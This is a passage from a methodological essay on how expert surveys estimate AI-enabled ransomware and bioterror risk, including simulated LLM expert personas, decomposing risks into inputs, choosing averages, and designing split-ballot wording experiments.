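independent experts. Five personas with a correlation of 0.9 are worth about 1.1 experts, and so are a thousand. Nine people with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 2.6. Both correlations are invented, since measuring them would require the true answers, but copies of one model must be nearer the first case than nine specialists who trained and worked in different places.

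Models from different companies can agree on a wrong answer. According to the worksheet for one question, victims pay in 30% of cases and the average payment is \$550,000. The average ransom that experts had to estimate could mean either the average among victims who pay, which is \$550,000, or the average over all successful attacks, which is \$165,000. SaferAI meant the first, and the human experts answered accordingly. But for the easiest task, four of the five GPT-5.1 personas and four of the five Opus 4.1 personas gave figures between \$170,000 and \$180,000, close to the average over all successful attacks.

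Lorenz and Fritz then clarified the wording, and all ten estimates rose to between \$550,000 and \$580,000, more than triple their previous level. The range was narrow under both wordings.

The feedback round made Opus 4.1's estimates worse. The one persona that had used the intended reading lowered its estimate from \$575,000 to \$275,000 after seeing that the panel's average was \$254,000. It wrote, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom. Should moderate downward." The GPT-5.1 persona in the same position kept its estimate and correctly suggested that the others were mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment. Opus 4.1 cited the panel's answers in half of all its written reasons, which must be nearly all of those from the second round, since there was nothing to cite in the first. The human experts did so in 0.6% of theirs, though they may have been influenced without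 writing it down.

This case may also be relevant to SaferAI's own comparison. A simulated expert who answered \$165,000 where people answered \$550,000 would be exactly 70% too low, which is the largest shortfall Murray and colleagues found for quantities. Nobody has shown that Claude Sonnet 4.5 made this mistake, and the match may be a coincidence. Until someone checks, which would be easy, caution is only one possible reason for the low estimates.

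Close agreement among copies of the model is evidence that it answers a particular wording consistently, but not evidence about ransomware. Lorenz and Fritz reran the whole nine-expert study on GPT-5.1 in about eleven minutes for \$11, so a designer could still use the copies to test several versions of a questionnaire and find a trap like the ransom question before taking up weeks of nine specialists' time.

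### Where models stand on these benchmarks

The experts' estimates are conditional on which task a model can solve, so they still apply when a new model comes out. Readers only have to look up which task current models can solve. When SaferAI ran the pilot, OpenAI's o1 could reliably solve Cybench tasks that took the fastest human team up to about half an hour. At that level, the two groups' estimates weren't yet very far apart. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, solved 20% of the benchmark. For the December study, Murray and colleagues based the current level on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had solved 55%, and Lorenz and Fritz list it at 60% in a table of scores from March 2026.

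AI's score on BountyBench depends on what counts as solving a task. In scores from December 2025, the best system at finding vulnerabilities unaided found 12.5% of them, the best at exploiting them succeeded on 67.5%, and the best at repairing them succeeded on 90%. SaferAI used the lowest score, 12.5%, to represent current AI.

AI companies have since replaced all these models, so what SaferAI called saturation, when AI can solve every task on both benchmarks, may no longer be hypothetical. Experts disagreed most about that case. In early 2025, a government could have used either group's estimate from the pilot and reached much the same conclusion about the models available then. For a model that can solve the hardest of the five tasks, a government would have to decide whether the criminals' chance of success is 38% or more than 70%.

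## How do splitting the question and combining the answers affect the spread?

SaferAI asked its experts about ten numbers that determine how much damage ransomware does in a year, including a criminal group's chance of success, and calculated the yearly damage from the answers. In its 2025 biorisk survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the yearly risk of an epidemic in a single question. An expert with perfectly consistent beliefs would reach the same total either way, but real experts often don't. With either method, the designers also have to combine a panel's answers into one published figure.

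### A model of lone attackers

Righetti splits the yearly risk from lone attackers into six inputs. He estimates four of them separately for three groups of people, counting only those who could afford the equipment. An arrow in this table marks an estimate that changes in his AI scenario, and the last row is the product.

| | Doctorate in laboratory biology | Bachelor's degree in science or engineering | Others |
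|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would get past the other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |

The product includes the fifth input, a 20% chance that an attack grows into an epidemic. For people with doctorates and no further AI progress, the calculation is

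$$150{,}000 \times 0.20 \times 0.67 \times \frac{0.3}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 0.20 \approx 0.12\%$$

The three groups add up to 0.16% a year, or 1.14% in the AI scenario. Righetti's own figures of 0.15% and about 1.0% come from computer simulations that draw each input at random from a range. (In his tables, he describes the third row as the share whom the authorities would catch or stop, but the totals only work if it is the share who would get through, which also fits his name for it, the operational success rate.) The sixth input, the number of deaths in an epidemic, is the same in both cases.

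Splitting the risk shows where it comes from. Without further AI progress, about three-quarters of it comes from the 150,000 people with doctorates. In the AI scenario, about 60% comes from people with bachelor's degrees. Two experts asked only for the totals could agree on both while worrying about entirely different people, and they would then disagree about which safeguards to use.

The inputs also affect each other. The total would rise by about 0.53 percentage points if AI raised only the shares who could do the laboratory work, and by 0.04 points if it raised only the shares who would try. Together the two changes add 0.97 points, because the extra people who try are now much more likely to succeed. Righetti warns that ignoring such interactions could lead to a large underestimate. But the increase in attempts is his own assumption, based on the idea that more people would try something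 they expected to work. One of his reviewers considered the same change but decided it was too speculative. Without that increase, the other inputs in the table give a total of 0.69% instead of 1.14%.

His 90% ranges overlap a great deal, running from 0.02% to 1.4% without further AI progress and from 0.15% to 13% with it. Much of their width comes from uncertainty about how many people would try, and that number raises or lowers both figures together. The ratio between the figures is therefore better known than either figure, so the overlap does not imply that AI may make no difference.

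### What the reviewers made of it

Righetti chose his six subject-matter experts partly because their published views differed. He paid them \$1,000 each, and the five superforecasters \$400 each, for about five hours of work. The reviewers gave a 5th and a 95th percentile for every input and saw what the model calculated from them. They could depart from that result in their final estimates, and several did. The reviewers then saw one another's results and reasons and could revise their answers.

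The median final estimate was 0.1% a year, rising to 0.6% in the AI scenario. The reviewers' uncertainty grew with every input the estimate depended on. Without further AI progress, the typical subject-matter expert's 90% range was 20,000 to 238,000 for the number of people able to make a virus (a factor of 12), 0.01% to 1% for the yearly risk of an epidemic (a factor of 100), and 58 to 237,000 for expected deaths per year (a factor of about 4,000).

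Some reviewers disliked the method. One thought it would compound any errors and wrote, "I lose track of what I think as I work through". Another couldn't estimate the chance of getting past the other obstacles given success in the laboratory, because the two were too closely connected. By Righetti's count, five of the eleven questioned how useful it was to estimate this input, so some of the disagreement about it probably comes from how people understood it.

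### How small disagreements multiply

Disagreement between experts also grows as the steps multiply, and how fast it grows depends on whether the same people give high answers throughout. Imagine a panel whose upper quartile is three times its lower quartile on each of six steps. If an expert's answer on one step is unrelated to their answers on the others, high answers partly cancel low ones. The quartiles of the product then differ by a factor of

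$$3^{\sqrt{6}} \approx 15$$

The square root appears because multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, and the spread of a sum of unrelated quantities grows with the square root of their number. This assumes the answers follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the same experts give high answers on every step, the differences between experts don't cancel, and the factor is 3<sup>6</sup>, or 729.

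Real panels probably fall in between. If the correlation between any two steps is *ρ*, the factor is

$$3^{\sqrt{6+30\rho}}$$

A correlation of just 0.2 between answers to different steps raises the spread of the products from 15 to about 45. Someone who is generally worried about AI might well give high answers on the laboratory work, the number of attackers and the death toll. The correlation could also be negative, which would shrink the spread. An expert who already has a total in mind may give a low answer on one step to make up for a high one on another.

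The same arithmetic can be used to work out the disagreement on each step from the spread of the total. In the survey about the laboratory trial, the middle half of the panel's risk estimates spanned a factor of 200. If those estimates depended on six equally disputed steps and the same people gave high estimates on all of them, the quartiles on each step would only have to differ by a factor of 2.4. If people's estimates on different steps were unrelated, the quartiles would have to differ by a factor of nearly nine. If an experiment then removed all disagreement about one step, the spread of the total would fall from 200-fold to 83-fold in the first case and to about 126-fold in the second. So it is not surprising that forecasters who made similar predictions about novices' skill still disagreed widely about the risk.

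Designers can make the spread disappear by combining the answers to each step before multiplying. This can also change the level. Consider three experts and two steps:

| | First step | Second step | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 80% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Expert B | 1% | 80% | 0.8% |
| Expert C | 40% | 40% | 16% |
| Median | 40% | 40% | 0.8% |

The median of the three products is 0.8%. If the designers take the median of each step and then multiply those medians, they get 16%, which is twenty times what two of the three experts believe.

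### Many small questions or one large one

SaferAI favours small questions, partly because experts in its workshops found them easier to think about and agreed on them more easily. Murray and colleagues add that a broad question makes an expert weigh several factors at once, and that a detailed model shows which steps a safeguard should target.

Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that splitting a question has drawbacks. Experts who estimate whether a state's hackers would get into a network can draw on experience of how such attempts usually end, without knowing every way in. If the survey asks about particular ways in instead, their answers can't allow for one that the designers left out. Experts may also picture different methods at different steps, so multiplying their estimates may give the probability of an attack that nobody had in mind. For these reasons, Murray and colleagues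 avoid splitting a step when records show how often attackers succeed at it but not how they do it.

Easier agreement is a doubtful advantage, because experts who agree on every step but would give very different totals must disagree about how the steps fit together. The designers settled that disagreement themselves when they chose the formula, and the published spread is narrow because they never asked the experts about it. SaferAI argues that experts who give different totals may have imagined different attacks, and that narrow questions make everyone consider the same one. Either explanation could be right for a given panel. Righetti's procedure helps to distinguish them, because a reviewer whose final estimate differs from the calculated one can explain what the calculation missed.

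In cyber, a formula that combines separate estimates can leave out how attackers and defenders react. Suppose AI doubles the chance that a ransomware attack succeeds. If the number of attacks stays the same, the damage doubles. But criminals might respond to the higher profits by attacking twice as often, and the damage would quadruple. Or companies might respond to their losses by improving their defences, and the damage would hardly rise. SaferAI's models treat the inputs as independent and the defences as fixed. An expert who answers one question about total damage can allow for these reactions, but nobody can tell from the number alone whether they did.

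A more complicated model can include such connections. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends Bayesian networks, in which the probability of one event can depend on whether others have happened, and uses phishing as its example. But every connection adds something to estimate, and where there are no data, experts have to supply the estimate.

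Splitting a question can also push the combined estimate down. Righetti warned his reviewers about this "multiple-stage fallacy", which has two causes. First, people are reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%, and small shortfalls multiply. If each of six steps has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the combined probability is 53%, but an expert who answers 70% each time gets 12%. Second, people forget that each step assumes success at the previous ones, so they don't allow for the greater skill and determination of anyone who has got that far. However, a model that leaves out a real obstacle gives an estimate that is too high.

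Research on ordinary estimates partly supports splitting the question. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental decomposition*, found that splitting improved accuracy when the answer was an extreme number and people were very unsure of it, but often reduced accuracy otherwise. The yearly risk of an engineered epidemic is both extreme and uncertain. But splitting should help most when people know more about the parts than about the whole. There are statistics on the number of biology doctorates, but people know much less about how many people would try to start an epidemic.

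The best number of questions may lie somewhere in the middle. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) surveyed eight researchers about a different AI risk, using three successive versions of their questionnaire. The first asked about every variable in their model, which took too long and was hard to reason about. The second asked for one overall judgment of each scenario, which required respondents to keep too much in mind and didn't reveal what drove their answers. The third asked about a few main factors, and respondents had no complaints about the number of questions. Levy and colleagues consider the right level of detail an open question and think it probably depends on the type of risk. Their experience is useful for planning a survey, but a questionnaire that respondents find easier to answer may not produce more accurate estimates.

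### Which average?

The choice of average can change the headline estimate severalfold. The nine experts in the earlier example put the yearly risk of an attack at 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 1%, 3% and 10%. The arithmetic mean is the sum of their answers divided by nine. The geometric mean is the ninth root of the product, which in effect averages the ratios between the answers. The table shows the averages for these answers and what happens to them if one expert answers differently.

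| | Median | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 0.3% | 0.33% | 1.7% |
| Highest answer is 1% instead of 10% | 0.3% | 0.25% | 0.7% |
| Lowest answer is 0.0001% instead of 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.20% | 1.7% |

The arithmetic mean depends heavily on the highest answers and hardly at all on the lowest. The geometric mean responds to both, and is zero if anyone answers zero.

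The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the nine experts is right and nobody knows which. The chance of an attack this year is then 1.7%, and a government calculating expected deaths should use that figure. But two-thirds of that figure comes from one expert's estimate. The mean is mostly a mistake if that expert misread the question, as some of Righetti's respondents apparently did, while the median discards the panel's best evidence if the expert had seen convincing test results that the others hadn't. Someone has to read the expert's reasons to find out, because averaging the numbers can't show which case applies.

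The same choice between the median and the average arises with one person's uncertainty. Righetti puts expected deaths without further AI progress at 2,000 a year, although 0.15% of 2.5 million is 3,750. The 2,000 is probably the median of his simulated results rather than their average. His range for those results is 146 to 35,000, and if they follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their average is about four times their median. The AI scenario has a similarly wide range, so its average would also be about four times its median. He values the increase between the two scenarios, 12,000 deaths a year, at about \$100 billion. Using averages would raise that to around \$400 billion without changing any of his beliefs.

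When experts give ranges, designers also have to combine them. They can use a mixture distribution, which treats each expert as equally likely to be right and pools their whole ranges, or they can combine the lower limits and the upper limits separately. Suppose Expert A's 90% range is 0.01% to 0.1% and Expert B's is 1% to 10%. A mixture has a 90% range from about 0.013% to 7.8%, a factor of 600. Taking the geometric mean of each pair of limits gives 0.1% to 1%, a factor of ten. The second range looks more precise, but each expert thinks there is less than a 5% chance that the truth lies inside it.

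Righetti's method of taking the median of each percentile leaves out most of the disagreement between his reviewers. Murray and colleagues draw random samples across experts and steps, which can preserve the disagreement. Each run of such a simulation can use one expert's answers for all the steps or pick an expert separately for each step, a choice that readers rarely see. If the same experts give the higher answers at every step, using one expert per run keeps the full 729-fold spread from the earlier example. Picking separately for each step mixes high answers with low ones as if they were unrelated, and reduces the spread to about fifteenfold.

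### Ratios of medians

Reports often express uplift by dividing the median estimate with AI by the median without it. That ratio may not describe what anyone on the panel thinks. Suppose three experts give these yearly risks:

| | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.1% | 0.9% | 9 |
| Expert B | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1 |
| Expert C | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| Median | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1 |

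The median risk rises from 0.3% to 0.9%, which would be reported as a threefold uplift. Yet Expert A sees a ninefold uplift and the other two experts see none. The median of the three individual uplifts is 1, which hides Expert A's concern. Comparing geometric means would give an uplift of 2.1, and comparing arithmetic means would give 1.6. All four figures correctly summarize the same answers.

A ratio of medians can also hide uplift. If Expert A's estimate had risen from 0.1% to 0.3%, Expert B's had stayed at 0.3%, and Expert C's had risen from 1% to 10%, the median would have stayed at 0.3% even though two of the three experts expected AI to raise the risk.

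In Righetti's review, the median risk among all eleven reviewers rose sixfold in the AI scenario, from 0.1% to 0.6%, but among the six subject-matter experts it only tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%. The experts' median for expected deaths rose even less, from 5,000 to 7,000 a year, a factor of 1.4. An expert who thought AI would triple the chance of an epidemic without making epidemics less deadly should also have tripled the expected deaths. The simpler explanation for the mismatch is that the four medians come from different people, though some of the experts may have changed their minds about how deadly an epidemic would be.

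The fivefold rise in the 2025 biorisk survey, from 0.3% to 1.5%, is also a ratio of medians. In principle, two of the 46 experts could have produced it alone if, under both conditions, half of the others had given very low answers and half had answered 1.5% or more. A real panel is unlikely to divide that way, but only the experts' individual ratios can show how many of them expected a rise close to fivefold.

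## How could a survey test whether its own design produced its spread?

The most direct test is a split-ballot experiment, in which randomly chosen halves of the panel answer different versions of the same question. One half might estimate the risk from attackers with "access to AI", while the other half reads the same question with an added sentence saying that the system's safeguards are off. Because the split is random, the halves should hold similar beliefs, so a gap too large to be luck must come from the wording.

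The designers can compare the medians of the two halves to see whether the wording changes the level of the answers, and compare the spreads to see whether one version leaves more to respondents' own assumptions.

Nobody appears to have published a split-ballot experiment on weapons experts or specialists in AI misuse, though one could exist in an appendix or in unpublished work. The closest published examples surveyed other groups on other topics. The AI Impacts surveys, for instance, randomly assigned AI researchers to different answer formats.

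Grace and colleagues also used random assignment to check a wording change that they hoped would not affect answers. They added an example about bias in AI models to their definition of AI safety research, then gave 1,329 respondents either the old or the new definition. The two groups gave almost the same answers about how much priority such research deserves, so the researchers pooled the answers. With that many respondents, they would probably have noticed a shift of 0.15 standard deviations, so this is good evidence that the change had little effect.

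The effect was much larger among members of the public. In a survey that accompanied the 2022 tournament, college graduates gave a median chance of 2% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, they saw the odds of some familiar events, including death by lightning, and gave their answer by filling in the blank in "1 in X". The median was then 1 in 30 million. The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show which change mattered. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers might show a similar effect to some degree, though their training may protect them from it.

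Biosecurity experts might too. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it is probably the most valuable wording experiment left to run on them. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a Forecasting Research Institute post about future tournaments, lists better ways of eliciting low probabilities among five research topics. The institute also promised more work on such methods when it published its 2025 biorisk survey.

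### How many experts it takes

Small panels are bad at detecting wording effects because experts' answers already vary so much. Among the Forecasting Research Institute's 77 forecasters of the laboratory trial, the lower-quartile estimate of the yearly risk of a large outbreak was 0.005% and the upper-quartile estimate was 1%, a factor of 200. If the answers are log-normal, their logarithms follow a bell curve, whose quartiles are 1.35 standard deviations apart. The base-10 logarithm of 200 is 2.3, so the standard deviation *σ* is about 1.7 powers of ten. An answer one standard deviation above the median is then about 50 times the median.

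Suppose that one wording triples everyone's estimate. On the logarithmic scale, this is a shift *δ* of 0.48. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% "power") while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of experts they need in each half is then

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 200$$

The survey needs fewer experts if the same people answer both versions, because each person's general optimism or pessimism then cancels out. The total becomes *n* × (1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the correlation between a person's two answers.

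| True effect of the wording | Split-ballot, experts per half | Same experts, correlation 0.9 | Same experts, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 500 | 50 | 250 |
| Threefold | 200 | 20 | 100 |
| Tenfold | 46 | 5 | 23 |

(The smallest figures are a little too low, because the formula treats the standard deviation as known.)

The log-normal assumption is only a rough fit. If it held exactly, the median would be 0.07%, the geometric mean of the quartiles, but the panel's median was 0.3%. On a log scale, the low answers spread much further from the median than the high ones, and an answer of zero has no logarithm. A rank-based test handles both problems, and if the assumption does hold, it needs only about 5% more people than a test that relies on it.

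If the institute had split its 77 forecasters into halves, it would have had about a 23% chance of detecting a threefold effect. The halves would have had to differ almost sixfold to reach statistical significance, so a test that detected the threefold effect would also have exaggerated it.

Published advice on panel size doesn't solve this. Murray and colleagues cite Akins, Tolson and Cole (2005), who found no agreed size for a Delphi panel and noted that panels of fewer than ten are rare. Ten experts may be enough to collect the main arguments, but they are far too few to detect a modest effect from changing a question's wording.

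Recruiting 400 experts would be hard. At the 2025 biorisk survey's response rate of about 3%, it would take about 13,000 invitations, and there may not be that many suitable people. A single five-minute question should get a higher response rate than a survey that can take 15 hours. Payment also helps. Grace and colleagues got substantially more responses from a random group of researchers offered \$50 than from a random group offered nothing, and then offered the reward to everyone. Researchers could also spread the experiment over several studies. Six surveys the size of the 2025 one, each randomly assigning the same two wordings, would have 408 participants in total.

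### What an effect would explain

A threefold effect matters to anyone who uses the median, but it would explain very little of the spread. Suppose half of the 77 forecasters had read the question in a way that tripled their answers. Removing this ambiguity would reduce the ratio between the quartiles from 200 to about 190. For two equally common readings to account for half of the variance (the square of the standard deviation), they would have to produce answers that differ about 260-fold. A dozen experts would be enough to detect a gap that size.

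So a small panel can still rule out one enormous misunderstanding, the simplest explanation of a huge spread, but several moderate ones are harder to detect. Five unrelated ambiguities, each shifting estimates by a factor of ten, would together produce about 43% of the variance. The designers could test all five at once by randomly deciding, separately for each one, whether an expert's version of the survey clarifies it. Every expert then contributes to all five comparisons, so about 92 people are enough, provided the effects don't depend on one another.

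Alternatively, the designers could give half the panel a vague question and the other half a version that specifies every detail. If the precise version halved the variance, the ratio between the quartiles would fall from 200 to about 42. Detecting that drop would take about 66 experts in each half, although this calculation depends even more on the log-normal assumption.

### Asking the same experts twice

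Twenty experts are much easier to find than 400, but if each one answers both versions, an expert who has just answered 0.5% will remember it when answering the second. If the second answer ends up halfway, in ratio terms, between the first answer and what the expert would otherwise have said, a threefold effect will look like a 1.7-fold effect. An expert who notices that the two versions are logically equivalent may simply repeat the first answer, which would hide the framing effect entirely.

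The usual remedy is a crossover, where half the experts see version A first and half see version B first. This corrects for anything that moves all second answers in the same direction, such as alarming news between the rounds. But it doesn't remove anchoring, because the pull towards the first answer shrinks the gap between the two versions by the same proportion in both orders. Researchers can also compare the first answers alone, as in an ordinary split-ballot, but 20 people are far too few to test for a threefold effect this way.

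Waiting several weeks between the versions gives people time to forget their first answer, but their opinions also drift. If the correlation between experts' first and second answers falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the study needs 60 experts instead of 20. Some of them will also drop out. The institute's follow-up three months after its first survey lost 12 of 77 people.

A compromise is to show each expert only one version of the question about AI. Everyone first answers the same neutral question, such as the risk without AI, and is then randomly assigned to one of two halves, each of which gets a different version. The researchers compare the second answers after adjusting for the first. If the two answers correlate at 0.9, about 38 experts per half are enough to detect a threefold effect, which is almost exactly the size of the institute's panel. The neutral question can still anchor the second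 answer, but it affects both halves equally.

Designers can also test the wordings on people who are easier to recruit. Cruickshank (2018), in *Does the Elicitation Mode Matter?*, used student volunteers to compare ways of eliciting expert judgment, including an online version. Several hundred students or members of the public could show which details of a weapons question cause confusion, but not how much the wording would affect experts, whose firmer opinions may make them less sensitive to format. Such a test would also miss misreadings that come from expertise. For example, a virologist may attach a technical meaning to "make a virus" that a student has never heard of.

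### Asking experts how they read the question

Before running a survey, designers can look for misread questions by holding a handful of cognitive interviews. They show an expert the draft and ask them to restate the question in their own words. They then ask whether the expert counted laboratory accidents, who they pictured as the attacker, and what they assumed the attacker would have used instead of AI. If a fifth of experts misread a question, the chance of missing the problem is about one in three with five interviews and one in nine with ten. The interviews can reveal a misreading, but they are too few to show how common it is.

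Grace and colleagues tested their new questions this way on AI researchers and students. The practice seems uncommon in research on AI. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers with surveys of the public about AI and found that 38 had no feedback from participants at the design stage. Expert panels may do better or worse.

SaferAI confirmed the two misreadings in its malware pilot only in conversations after the workshop. The IDEA protocol guide by Hemming and colleagues (2017), which Murray and colleagues followed, uses the group discussion partly to resolve ambiguous wording, but by then the experts have already given their first estimates. The *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke and Goossens, 2000), written for nuclear safety studies, includes a dry run before the real elicitation, which would catch such problems earlier.

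Researchers can also ask the whole panel a few closed questions at the end, such as "Did you count accidental releases?" This takes a minute and shows whether people who counted accidents gave higher estimates. The comparison is weaker than a split-ballot because respondents weren't randomly assigned an interpretation. People who worry about laboratories may be more likely to count accidents and also more worried in general. But if the two groups gave similar estimates, the ambiguity about accidents probably contributed little to the spread.

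### Questions with known answers

Cooke weights experts by their answers to test questions whose true answers are known, and Cooke and Goossens make such questions a standard step. These questions can also test a response format. Suppose half of a panel estimates the yearly frequency of ten rare but well-recorded events in percentages and the other half uses "1 in X". The results would show which format is more accurate, whereas a split-ballot on the weapons question can show only that the formats differ. However, a format that is accurate for lightning might be inaccurate for bioterrorism, where experts have no frequencies to remember.

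Researchers can detect some errors in survey answers without knowing the true values. Grace and colleagues found that 196 of their 2,778 respondents gave probabilities that fell over time, although an event can't be less likely to have happened by a later date. Others typed a calendar year when the question asked for a number of years. A weapons survey could similarly check whether anyone rates an epidemic with at least a million deaths as more likely than one with at least 100,000. Such answers are a sign of haste or confusion, and if many of them lie at the extremes, part of the spread comes from error.

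Questions that will resolve soon serve a similar purpose, and experts can't look up the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters predicted twelve results of the laboratory trial, and those results became known within months. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) explains that this is difficult for the largest risks because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. For this reason, the 2022 tournament included "early warning" questions, such as how much the largest AI experiment would cost by 2024. But the institute found no link between short-term accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so these questions are more useful for comparing wordings than for deciding which expert is right about weapons.

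Researchers would need to ask about roughly 100 unrelated rare events to tell with any confidence whether an expert who gives each a 0.3% chance or one who gives each a 3% chance is right. The probability that none of the 100 events occurs is 74% if the first expert is right and 5% if the second is.

### What the researchers should publish

A separate record of each round shows how far the answers narrowed and who changed theirs. First-round answers are the best evidence about the questionnaire, because discussion has not yet corrected any misreadings. If the spread narrows sharply after discussion, the researchers should ask the people who changed their answers whether they now read the question differently or see the risk differently. Jünger and colleagues (2017), in guidance on Delphi studies known as CREDES, recommend reporting each round separately, along with any changes to the questions.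 They also advise piloting any material given to experts beforehand, to find out how it affects their judgments. In this field, that would include every baseline estimate supplied to the experts. The report should compare the same people in both rounds, so that dropouts don't look like changes of opinion.

Publishing each expert's answers lets readers see patterns that medians and quartiles hide, such as two separate clusters, many answers at exactly 1%, or a few zeros. It also lets other researchers combine the answers differently and calculate each expert's own uplift. Cooke's principles for expert judgment require that reviewers be able to examine the experts' assessments and reproduce the results. The appendix to Murray and colleagues' pilot comes close to this and also prints the experts' reasons. In a biological survey, the reasons may have to stay private, and even numbers can identify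 someone if the table also gives their profession. Publishing the numbers with only a code for each person avoids most of that risk.

Readers also need the exact wording, the order of the questions, any figures the experts saw, how many people the researchers invited, and whose answers they removed. Grace and colleagues published their full questionnaire and a diagram of which respondents got which questions. They had also registered their analysis in advance. Registration matters especially for wording experiments, because a survey allows so many comparisons. If a team tests 20 changes that make no difference, each at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one "effect", assuming that the tests are independent. Registration would also commit the team, before anyone knows which answers will be removed, to a rule for excluding people who misread the question.
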